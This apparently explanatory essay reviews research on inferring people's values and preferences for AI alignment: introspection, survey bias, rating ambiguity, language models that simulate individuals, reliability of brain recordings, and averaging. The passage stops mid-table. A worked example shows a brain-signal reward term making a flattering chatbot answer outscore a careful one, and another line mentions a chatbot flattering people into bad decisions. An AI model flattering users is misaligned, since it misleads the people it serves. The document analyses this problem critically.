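In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers mentioned qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

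The shoppers were probably sincere but wrong about why they chose. No pair was better than the others, so they had no good reason for preferring one. Someone choosing between a warm pair and a cheap pair might explain her choice accurately, so this doesn't show that people never know why they choose.

A later experiment, reported by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg in 2012, dealt more directly with values. Participants rated moral statements on a paper survey. The researchers then used a conjuring trick to reverse two of the statements and asked participants to explain their answers. Of the 160 participants, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Some of them may have held the original opinion only weakly. But a system given only the explanation could not have distinguished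 it from a report of a long-held view.

### What people keep to themselves

People who know what they want may still not say it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, as when people who didn't vote tell a pollster that they did. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure, which can include fear of punishment.

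In 2022 Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians online about the invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 71 per cent said they supported the war. The survey also included a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing their own view. One group sees a list of harmless items, another sees the same list with support for the war added, and everyone reports only how many items they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60 per cent of the second group must have counted the extra item. Support for the war was 61 per cent by this method.

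The true gap may be wider than ten points, because nervous respondents can understate their count too, and people may hide more from neighbours or the police than from an online survey. The method also estimates how many people are concealing their views but doesn't identify which people, which is a drawback for an AI system that serves individuals.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried to avoid guarded answers by having 20 people make small talk with a friendly chatbot for about a month. A language model then inferred their values from the conversations. The chatbot's instructions did not mention values, so nothing prompted it to ask questions that invite respectable answers. But after seeing the results, 17 of the 20 were worried about companies using the technology this way. People who expect a chatbot to profile them may choose their words more carefully.

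### Whether calm, private speech is more honest

Stuart Armstrong uses an imaginary alien researcher called Alice to ask how we know that we should trust what people say in private and when they are calm. Alice notices that people say different things in public and in private, and when emotional and when calm. In her own species, the authentic statements are the emotional, public ones, so she assumes that ours are too.

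She finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also obey them, so the praise fits their behaviour better than the mockery does. If we take her aside to explain her mistake, she discounts what we say because it is calm and private. If we explain it in a passionate public speech, she discounts that too, because she can tell we planned it. More conversation will not correct her, because she judges corrections by the same rule she uses to decide which statements to trust.

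Some readers disagreed that Alice was wrong. One objected that calm, private statements were not closer to their own values, because people sometimes use strong emotion to express things they would otherwise hold back. A woman who shouts that she hates her job may be exaggerating or admitting something she has suppressed for years.

Another reader suggested finding facts that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements are more often true. For example, we could compare what people say about their drinking with the bottles in their bins. This would be useful, but to apply the result to values, we would have to assume that people are honest about their values in the same settings where they are honest about facts.

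Alice's question covers both private versus public speech and calm versus emotional speech, and the answers may differ. The Russian survey is a reason to trust private speech over public speech when the speaker has something to fear, but it doesn't bear on whether to trust calm speech over emotional speech. Being calm gives people time to reflect, but also time to think of the respectable answer. Calm speech therefore seems to deserve more weight when the main risk is that people will speak hastily, and less when the main risk is that they will be too embarrassed to say what they want.

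### One word with several meanings

Listeners can misunderstand even a frank and self-aware speaker. When asked "How helpful was this answer?", some raters may well take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean comforting or actionable. The question would then lack measurement invariance, which means it would not measure the same thing in different people or groups. Repeating the question will not reveal the problem, since each rater may answer consistently.

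Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the right remedy depends on why raters disagree. If raters want different things, a chatbot could adapt to each of them. If they only read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

Anchoring vignettes can help detect such differences. They are short, fixed descriptions that every respondent rates alongside whatever the researcher is studying. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues used them to compare how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more. But everyone had also rated the same imaginary citizens, including a man who cannot vote and suffers in silence without clean water. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of these citizens, the order of the two countries reversed. The Chinese respondents had applied a lower standard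 for what counted as having a say.

A developer could do the same with "helpful". For example, three raters could score three fixed replies to someone who has just lost her job, and then score a new reply from the chatbot.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the rules on redundancy pay | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Lists three things to do this week | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Offers sympathy | 40 | 20 | 90 |
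| New reply | 75 | 55 | 75 |

Ben ranks the fixed replies in the same order as Ana but scores each one 20 points lower, so he is just a harsher judge. Both put the new reply halfway between the list and the explanation. Cara ranks the fixed replies in the opposite order and puts the new one halfway between the list and the sympathy. She probably gave it 75 because she found it fairly comforting. Someone who read only the last row would wrongly conclude that Ana and Cara agree and Ben disagrees. Fixed replies would also have helped with the PRISM raters whose scores were nearly all low, because a harsh rater would have marked the fixed replies down too.

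The vignettes show that Cara is using a different standard, but not why. She may understand the word differently, or she may think that someone who has just lost her job needs sympathy more than information. The developer could ask which reply she would want herself. If she chose the explanation, the difference would probably be in how she understands the word, not in what she wants.

#### What people mean by truthful AI

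Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, looked for such differences in what 1,500 people wrote for the PRISM survey. The respondents were English-speaking online workers asked to tell an imaginary AI system how to behave in two to five sentences. One researcher coded every answer for the values it mentioned, and another independently coded a tenth of them. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

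Most people who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without defining them. Those who said more meant different things by it. Some wanted facts from all sides so that they could make up their own minds, and others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group mentioned science or processes such as peer review, and some wanted to hear things that were unpopular or politically incorrect.

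These requests can conflict. A chatbot that reports the expert consensus on vaccines will satisfy someone who trusts experts and seem biased to someone who doesn't. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed factually correct answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. The answers people chose would not reliably show what they meant by truth, either. In a sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the user picked the answer with the most factual errors, and users did not always notice the errors.

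The researchers go further than their evidence when they write that the 49 per cent request truthfulness "but define it differently". Most of these people gave no definition, and the researchers do not report how many gave each of the definitions they found. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they may have left out some of what people wanted. Someone who asked for expert sources, for example, might have been happy to hear from dissenters as well. The study is good evidence that conflicting definitions exist, but it does not show how common they are.

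The two researchers agreed only moderately when coding which values the answers expressed (kappa = 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They worked from the same written definitions but seem to have understood categories such as "helpful" differently.

### Literal and teaching speakers

A listener who understands the words still has to decide what they imply about cases the speaker did not mention. What they imply depends partly on whether the speaker was trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she only pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she also chooses her actions to inform whoever is watching.

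In one example, a robot watches a woman walk somewhere. The robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may cross the grass. If the grass is forbidden, she will use the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal walker, who isn't trying to teach the robot, is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher will always cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that the grass is allowed, and the woman takes the pavement. If the robot assumes that she is literal, it calculates

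P(grass allowed) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If the robot assumes that she is teaching, the probability is 0, because a teacher would have crossed the grass. But if she is being literal, that robot has inferred too much and may avoid good grass forever. A robot that assumes she is being literal when she is teaching remains uncertain when it could have been certain.

The same thing happens with speech. Suppose a man tells his assistant not to book meetings on Friday afternoons. If he was listing all his rules, then a meeting at seven o'clock on Monday morning must be acceptable, but it may not be if he was only mentioning what was on his mind.

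Yun and colleagues' language model inferred too much from one man's silence. It gave him 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security because he had never mentioned it, though he had given himself 5. His silence would have been informative if he had been trying to give a full account of his values, but he was making small talk. When he read the model's reasoning, he decided that it was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. He may have learned something about himself or deferred to a fluent explanation.

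Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot want the same outcome, mistaking a teacher for a literal person works at least as well as mistaking a literal person for a teacher. The proof compares both mistakes with the case where a robot correctly takes a literal person literally. A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with that robot as a literal person would. The robot already responds to the literal person in the best possible way, so treating her as a teacher cannot improve the result.

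They then tested the idea on data from 60 people who had crossed a grid on which some colours of tile might lose them points. Some people played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would study their route and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. The program that assumed teaching did worst with people who were not trying to teach, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, it did no better than the literal program even with people who were trying to teach. One reason seems to be that people teach unevenly, since the literal model better described 30 per cent of those trying to. Simulations suggested that this explained only part of the result.

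These results support reading people literally when a system is unsure what they mean, especially when it is unsure about what they have left out. But the experiment was about routes across a grid, and ordinary conversation relies on speakers choosing their words to be informative. If a host says that some of her guests are vegetarian, we infer that the others eat meat, although she has not said so. It would be hard to talk to a listener who did not draw such inferences.

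#### Why better prediction can mean worse understanding

Milli and Dragan also show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. In a version of their example, a friend offers to visit nine people. Three want to be alone; two of them say so and one says "I'm fine". Six want company; four of them say so and two say "I'm fine".

Two models predict how often people say "I'm fine". Both are right about people who want to be alone, and both wrongly treat wanting company and wanting to be alone as equally common. They differ on people who want company, who actually say "I'm fine" a third of the time. The first model has this rate right, while the second puts it at two thirds. When someone says "I'm fine", the first model gives even odds that she wants company, and the second gives odds of two to one. The second model's odds are correct for these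 nine people because its error about what people say happens to cancel its error about how many want company.

### Language models that predict people's answers

Language models can read far more of what someone has said than most human listeners would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours. They then gave the transcripts to a language model, which tried to answer survey questions as each person would. It matched 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their earlier answers, so the researchers rated the model 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves.

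The 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* puts this figure at 83 per cent for interviews, 82 per cent for survey answers and 86 per cent for both together. A model given only demographic details scored 74 per cent, so the two-hour interviews added nine points.

A score of 83 per cent does not mean 83 per cent of perfect knowledge, because scores on this measure can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 80 per cent of the time. It would score 0.80/0.68, or 118 per cent. The measure also treats whatever people say as correct, so a model that perfectly predicted what Russians told pollsters about the war would be marked correct even when it repeated their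 falsehoods.

Predicting what people would *do* seems to be harder. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 people for about an hour, then asked the people what they would do in 25 moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0 per cent of their choices with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about them. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 40.7 per cent. The results rule out the transcript improving accuracy by more than about three percentage points. Nobody answered the dilemmas twice, so we don't know how consistent people's own choices were.

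The transcripts did help the model guess people's personality types. But for 85 per cent of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues checked, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms, but had rarely said what they would do when two values conflicted. An auditor that had not seen their choices found relevant material about half the time. In those cases, the option this material favoured matched the person's choice only 35 per cent of the time, while guessing the most common answer would have been right 48 per cent of the time. People may not know how they make such decisions, or the interviewer may not have asked the right questions.

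Yun and colleagues' model did somewhat better at scoring values from casual conversation. It matched people's own scores exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64 per cent of the time, although random guesses would do the latter up to half the time. Some of the mismatches may have come from the questionnaire. One participant admitted misreading questions about leadership, and another thought that Koreans like her tended to pick middle answers. A woman who gave herself 5 for caring about nature accepted the model's 2 as fair, because she did little about it. Whether the model's score was wrong depends on whether caring means having a feeling or acting on it.

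A model can also be very consistent without telling people apart. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test in which language models repeatedly responded to the statement "I don't like changes" on behalf of 30 real people. One model answered 2 out of 5 on 552 of 560 attempts. Its average was close to the human average, 1.99 against 2.07, but the people's own answers ranged from 1 to 4. A developer who checked only the average and the consistency would have missed that the model almost always gave the same answer, whoever it was answering for. Even the model that agreed best with individuals had a correlation of only 0.26 with their answers.

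Some of these errors lean in one direction. Yun and colleagues' model overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. In Su and colleagues' study, when the model had the relevant evidence but misread it, it tended to expect people to follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, although they had been more pragmatic. There were only 31 such misreadings, and Yun and colleagues had only 20 participants, so neither pattern is certain to hold more widely.

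Other errors fall more heavily on some groups. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models of individuals that drew on extensive data about each person as well as demographics. The models were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found that using interviews rather than demographics alone narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. More information about each person seems to help, but a company that tested its system mainly on well-paid graduates would still overestimate its accuracy for everyone else.

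## What brain and body recordings can and cannot show

Brain and body recordings can detect a person's response to a photograph of chocolate even if she does not understand her own wants or is unwilling to admit them. But they measure only blood-oxygen levels, voltages or sweat. To find out how these relate to wanting, researchers usually compare them with what people choose and say, which is the evidence the recordings were meant to improve on.

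### From a recording to an estimate

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and electroencephalography (EEG). fMRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in brain cells. It covers the whole brain and can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood takes several seconds to respond and the person has to lie still in a scanner. EEG measures voltages at the scalp with electrodes. It detects changes within milliseconds and is cheap and portable, but it blurs together activity from different places and mostly misses structures deep in the brain.

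Signals from the rest of the body are easier to record but often more ambiguous. In a 1993 study by Peter Lang and colleagues, exciting pictures increased people's skin conductance, which rises when they sweat slightly, whether they found the pictures pleasant or unpleasant. Skin conductance alone therefore cannot distinguish delight from disgust. Activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning separates the two better, but people can control those muscles deliberately.

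Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, followed the usual steps for estimating satisfaction from a recording. Ten people each looked at 130 computer-generated pictures. For each one, they read the prompt for five seconds, saw the picture for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The researchers filtered out electrical interference and kept two seconds of each recording, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press to exclude the hand movement. They then trained several decoders, which are programs that predict the button press from the recording. The best decoder, which had already been trained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was right 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

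### A decoder learns the errors in its labels

The 80.7 per cent measures agreement with the button presses. Suppose a woman presses "satisfied" whenever a picture looks professional, although she would rather live with something scruffier. A decoder trained on her presses will learn whatever brain activity goes with seeing a professional-looking picture. If another decoder could detect which pictures she would like on her wall, it would score lower against her presses.

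Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a participant's finger slips on one press in ten, the slips won't match any consistent pattern in the recordings, so a decoder with enough data can learn to ignore them. But the presses used to test the decoder contain slips too, so even a perfect decoder would score only 90 per cent. The score alone doesn't show whether the remaining 10 per cent are the decoder's mistakes or the participant's slips.

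Zhang and colleagues had people judge every picture twice and discarded the trials in which the two answers conflicted. This removes many slips, but not the errors that people make both times. It also removes pictures that people were undecided about, for which a new source of evidence would be most useful.

The decoder may also have detected whether people noticed a mistake in the picture, rather than whether they liked it. Many of the prompts tested whether the system could count or arrange objects, such as one asking for seven ice cubes and three coins. Someone who notices an eighth ice cube will press "unsatisfied", and her brain may respond to the mistake whether or not she likes the picture.

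The need for labels is a particular problem for the people this system is meant to help, who cannot speak or move because of conditions such as motor neurone disease. All ten participants were healthy and could press buttons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that decoding is still limited without calibration to the individual, and someone who cannot press a button would struggle to supply the calibration data.

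### Why activity in a region does not prove a mental state

In 2011 the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in the *New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones. He had scanned 16 people and found that the sight and sound of a ringing phone activated the insular cortex, which he associated with love and compassion. Dozens of neuroscientists signed a reply pointing out that this region is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that studies of decision making link it more often to negative emotions such as disgust.

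Lindstrom had made what neuroscientists call a reverse inference, reasoning backwards from activity in a region to a mental state. How far this is justified depends on how often the region is active in other states. Suppose the insula responds every time someone feels love and a third of the time when she doesn't, and that we initially think it 10 per cent likely that she loves her phone. After seeing the insula respond, we should put the probability at

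P(love) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25

Scanning more people would make us more certain that ringing phones activate the insula, but activity there would still not be specific to love.

The brain regions that neuroscientists associate with value raise the same difficulty. One of them, the ventral striatum, responds when people expect a reward. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) reviews earlier research that also links it to effort, seeking novelty and confirming a rule one has been testing. If a rater's ventral striatum responds to a chatbot's answer, she may like the answer, find it unusual, or be pleased that she guessed what it would say.

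Decoders that use patterns across many brain regions can narrow down which mental state a recording reflects, but they can learn to separate only states that occur separately in their training data. If people liked every novel picture in the data, a decoder could not learn to tell novelty from liking.

### Wanting without liking

A response in the brain's reward system may also reflect wanting something without enjoying it. In an experiment published in 1989, Kent Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to remove nearly all the dopamine from the striatum of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do, and they still gaped at bitter tastes. They seemed to like sugar as much as before but would no longer do anything to get it.

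Rats cannot tell us what they enjoy, so this conclusion depends on treating their facial reactions as signs of pleasure. That is reasonable because human babies make similar faces in response to sweet and bitter tastes. In Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction, by contrast, people want a drug more than they like it.

An fMRI scan measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, so it cannot easily separate wanting from liking. If the woman's ventral striatum responds strongly to chocolate, she may be about to reach for it, but we can't conclude that she will enjoy it, let alone that she would choose it on reflection.

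### How repeatable the recordings are

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) found an average reliability of 0.397 for brain activity during tasks, based on 77 sets of results in which researchers had reported all their reliability figures. In 13 other sets, researchers had reported only the figures above some minimum, and the average was a misleadingly high 0.705. We could expect a scan of average reliability to have a correlation of at most √0.397, or about 0.63, with a perfect measure of what people want.

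Elliott and colleagues also examined 11 common tasks in two groups, of 45 and 20 people, who had been through the same scans twice. In the regions that the tasks were meant to activate, reliability ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The same scanners measured the average thickness of people's cortex with a reliability above 0.9, so the scanners don't explain the low values. The researchers attribute them to the tasks, which neuroscientists had mostly designed to produce the same response in everyone. The better a task does this, the less people truly differ on it, and reliability falls even if the group average is stable.

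They cite 0.9 as the reliability needed to interpret one person's result. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a researcher would have to average 14 equivalent scans of each person to raise reliability from 0.397 to 0.9.

Better measures could reduce that number. In a reply, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, Philip Kragel and colleagues argue that small samples and dated methods had made fMRI look less reliable than it can be. They cite eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional pictures that combined activity across many parts of the brain and reached short-term reliabilities above 0.75. These results do not show that measures of preference would do as well. *Reliability in adolescent fMRI within two years* offers some encouragement, reporting a reliability across the whole brain of 0.74 for a task involving choices between rewards at different times,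 compared with 0.44 for a task testing cognitive control. Elliott and colleagues recommend collecting more data from each person and designing tasks to bring out differences between people.

Even a fairly reliable scan may be less repeatable than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*, 30 adults twice did a task in which they could earn a few cents by risking unpleasant pictures and sounds. The reliability of their choices was at least 0.77. The reliability of activity in a brain region that responded to the conflict was 0.51 during the decision.

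Some of the instability comes from real changes in people. Flournoy, Bryce and colleagues (2023), in *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses*, scanned 30 teenage girls once a month for ten months while they looked at frightened and calm faces. The girls' responses were more consistent within a session than from one month to the next. Month-to-month changes within the same girl accounted for almost half the variation in responses, and some of these changes went along with changes in mood, sleep and stress. A scan may therefore reflect the effects of poor sleep the night before more than what the person generally wants.

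All these test-retest figures concern differences between people, so they limit how well a scan can show that one woman wants chocolate more than another does. Comparing one woman's responses to chocolate and apples within a single session is closer to what an assistant would need, and the figures do not directly limit how well a decoder can do that.

#### Seventy analyses of the same gambling data

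Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same recordings. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a 2020 study in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses about how brain activity changed with possible gains and losses. They all used one set of scans from 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. No two teams analysed the data the same way. They differed, for example, in how much they smoothed the images and how they corrected for head movements.

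For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a significant effect, and for three others only about 6 per cent did. For the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team's paper she read. The teams' brain maps were often more alike than their conclusions, and pooling the maps showed considerable agreement. A team that reran its own analysis would have got the same answer every time, so its choice of method could introduce a systematic error.

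### Forecasting markets from a few brains

The strongest evidence that brain recordings provide information beyond people's choices and statements comes from attempts to forecast markets. These attempts avoid the most serious circularity because researchers test the recordings against what other people later do.

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to put money towards 36 documentary films. The films were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where a project gets its money only if it reaches its target. The participants had $5 each, and the researchers carried out one of their decisions. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their targets.

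| What the model used | Accuracy for each participant's choices | Accuracy for Kickstarter outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (and, for Kickstarter, choices) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both of the above | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Participants' ratings and choices did no better than chance at forecasting which films would succeed, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, had some predictive value. Ratings predicted individual choices better than brain activity did, and adding brain activity to the ratings did not improve the predictions. However, the ratings' 86.4 per cent accuracy is probably inflated, because people gave them after choosing and may have wanted them to match their choices.

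These accuracies are modest, and with so few films they are also uncertain. An accuracy of 67 per cent means getting about 24 of the 36 films right, compared with about 18 by guessing. Results differed greatly by the type of picture on a film's page. Ten of the 12 films with a face reached their targets, compared with two of the 12 with a place and six of the 12 with text. Predicting success for every film with a face and failure for the rest would have been right 26 times. Nobody could have known this rule in advance, but a model with access to the whole brain might have learned something like it, since the brain responds differently to faces and places. Genevsky and colleagues report that the result for the accumbens held when they controlled for the type of picture, and that the largest group of predictive points was in the accumbens.

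A repeat of the study used 32 people and 36 more films. Forecasts based on brain activity were 61.1 per cent accurate, and those based on behaviour were 55.8 per cent accurate. But 22 of the 36 films failed, so predicting failure every time would also have been 61.1 per cent accurate. The statistical models provide better evidence, because in both studies they showed a significant relationship between activity in the accumbens and success.

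Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023), in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, found a similar relationship in a restaurant chain. They scanned 22 customers as they looked at 78 dishes, then obtained a year's sales figures. Activity at one of the three locations they tried in the ventral striatum correlated with sales at 0.28, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. That location was where activity had differed most between dishes the participants said they liked and dishes they said they disliked. The sales figures provided an independent test, but the researchers still needed people's ratings to choose the location.

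#### Forecasts for people unlike those in the scanner

A small group of volunteers is rarely typical of a market. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested how much this matters. They used brain scans of 32 people deciding about crowdfunding projects and 33 people watching online videos. They had 2,956 online workers choose among the same projects and 992 choose among the same videos, and divided these workers into quarters by how closely they matched the people scanned in characteristics such as age, education and employment.

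The table shows how many standard deviations an item's popularity rose, on average, when the signal rose by one standard deviation.

| Signal from the scanned group | Best-matched quarter | Worst-matched quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding: choices | 0.44 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Crowdfunding: accumbens activity | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Videos: choices | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |
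| Videos: accumbens activity | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Forecasts from brain activity worked about equally well for both quarters. Forecasts from choices got worse as the match got worse, and this decline was unlikely to be chance in a test that combined the two experiments (p = 0.012). But the video experiment only weakly supports the idea that forecasts from choices need a representative sample, because choices in that experiment did not forecast anything even for the best-matched quarter.

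The "markets" in this study were also online workers answering questions. Their preferences correlated only weakly with the actual results of the projects (0.12) and videos (0.24). The study provides good evidence that accumbens responses can generalize to different groups of people, but much less evidence about what those people would do with their own money.

### Why a market forecast says little about one person

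Genevsky and colleagues explain their results by dividing the value of an option into a part that people share and a part that is peculiar to each person:

value to one person = shared value + individual value

On this account, the accumbens responds early and mostly to the shared part. Regions further forward in the brain then bring in memories, circumstances and other personal considerations. Averaging over 30 people cancels much of the individual part, which helps a film company. But an assistant serving a woman with unusual tastes needs that individual part, and it could learn the shared part from sales figures without scanning anyone.

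The part of the response that people share is also weak in any one recording. For the crowdfunding scans, the 2025 study reports agreement of 0.44 between people's accumbens responses, but the accompanying statistics indicate that this is the reliability of the whole group's average. With 32 people, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.02 for a single person. The 2017 study does report that models based on one person's scans forecast Kickstarter outcomes with 55.5 to 80.5 per cent accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 59.1 per cent for the group, since averaging ought to improve accuracy. Even if the single-person result is right, it shows only that one person's brain activity can help predict the market, which doesn't mean it reveals much about that person.

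Forecasting what people will buy also does not show what they want on reflection. A signal that forecast cigarette sales perfectly would not show that smokers were glad to smoke. The 2017 study gives a practical reason for this concern, because the signal that generalised best came before people had finished thinking. Soon after each film appeared, activity in the accumbens differed between the films people chose and those they rejected. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers associate with weighing different considerations, showed this difference later, and it predicted individuals' choices but not the market.

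### Feeding brain signals to AI systems

Zhang and colleagues used their decoder to control an image generator. The system generated a picture, and the decoder estimated from the viewer's EEG how likely she was to be satisfied. If the probability was below 50 per cent, a language model processed the picture and rewrote the prompt, and the system tried again, up to five times. The EEG determined whether the system tried again but not how the prompt changed.

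Five people judged the results for seven image generators. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, they were satisfied with 65 per cent of first pictures and 92 per cent of final ones, and the average rating rose from 3.67 to 4.16 out of 5. With the older Stable Diffusion XL, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 3 to 28 per cent.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of the EEG from the effect of rewriting the prompt. Suppose rewriting did nothing, and every GPT-4o picture had a 65 per cent chance of satisfying the viewer. A decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time would correctly accept 52 pictures in 100 (0.65 × 0.8) and wrongly accept seven (0.35 × 0.2). About 88 per cent of the accepted pictures would then be satisfactory, so the EEG could account for most of the gain. But rewriting every prompt several times without any EEG might have worked as well. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same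 calculation gives a rise from 3 per cent to only about 12, so rewriting probably helped there. The researchers could have settled the question by adding a group for whom the system rewrote prompts at random. Anyone able to press a "try again" button could also reject unsatisfactory pictures directly, which would avoid the decoder's errors.

Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, proposes using brain signals in training as well. His "reinforcement learning from human brain" is so far only a theory. It would record raters while they judged a chatbot's answers and add a term to the quantity that RLHF maximises:

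score = reward from ratings + α × brain value − β × drift from the original model

The brain value is a number derived from activity in regions such as the ventral striatum, and α sets how much it counts. The last term, which RLHF often already includes, discourages the chatbot from changing too much. Its β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model. Nobody can scan a rater's response to every answer a chatbot might produce, so a second model would usually have to predict the brain value, adding its own errors.

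Suppose the ratings give a careful answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the brain values are 0.2 and 0.7. Ignoring the last term, the careful answer scores higher when α is 0, at 0.8 against 0.6. When α is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.95 against 0.90. The brain signal changes which answer scores higher only when it favours a different answer from the ratings, and then someone has to decide which to trust. If developers choose the α that best predicts future ratings, they are again treating the ratings as correct. If they choose a higher one, they are making a normative assumption that the brain signal is a better guide than the raters' own judgments.

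Donoso also suggests giving more weight to ratings when brain signals indicate that the rater is confident. This seems more promising, because developers could test it without deciding what people really want. If the signal works, raters should contradict themselves less often on the ratings it marks as confident. It would still have to do better than asking raters how sure they are.

### Whether brain data would help with alignment

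Donoso argues that everything people write or choose starts as brain activity, so recordings could contain information that never reaches their behaviour, such as hesitation, effort and the alternatives they considered. This is plausible, but even when a recording contains information about what someone wants, we may not be able to tell which part of the recording holds it.

Stuart Armstrong has argued that even complete access to the workings of someone's mind would not be enough to work out what they want. We would also need labels showing which parts were beliefs, preferences or biases, as we would for Alice the poker player. Labels for real brains come from experiments in which people choose, rate and report, and from researchers' judgements about which responses to trust. Once we have assumed some of these labels, brain data could still favour one account of a person over another. For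 example, if we accept that a certain signal reflects temptation, it might help us tell a lapse from a change of mind.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes hopes neuroscience can explain how circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social drives such as compassion, so that designers might build something similar into an AI system. This would not require decoding what a particular person wants.

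Donoso cites a proposal by Patrick Mineault and colleagues that brain data is worth using when it is cheaper than behavioural data or when behaviour cannot supply the information. Clicks and ratings cost far less than scans, so for most people the case for brain data depends on the second condition. The case is clearest for someone who is paralysed and cannot speak. Researchers have already decoded words from the brain activity of people attempting to talk. This decoding can be checked against a much better standard, because the person knows what she was trying to say and may be able to correct mistakes. Such a device lets her state her preferences again, though she still faces the usual difficulties of putting them into words.

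## Whether averaging over many people removes bias

Averaging the answers of thousands of people reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares.

Suppose a company wants to know how much criticism its users would like from a chatbot, on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. It asks *n* of them. We can write each answer as

answer = true average + b + e

The shared bias *b* is the same for everyone. For example, people may like to think that they welcome criticism, and so answer 5 points too high. The individual error *e* covers everything that makes one person's answer differ from another's, including her tastes and her mood that day. It averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s*. Any two people's errors may also be correlated, with correlation ρ (rho), because something has pushed both the same way. If the news that week is full of stories about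 a chatbot that flattered people into bad decisions, many users may ask for more criticism than usual.

The average of the *n* answers is wrong by *b* plus the average of the individual errors. When we square this and take the expected value, the cross term disappears because the individual errors average zero. That leaves b² plus the variance of the average error. The *n* errors contribute *n* variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs², and averaging divides their sum by n²:

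variance of the average error = (n × s² + n(n − 1) × ρs²) / n² = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The whole formula is therefore

expected squared error = b² + s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows the square root of this error when b is 5, s is 20 and ρ is 0.05.

| People asked | Typical error of the average |
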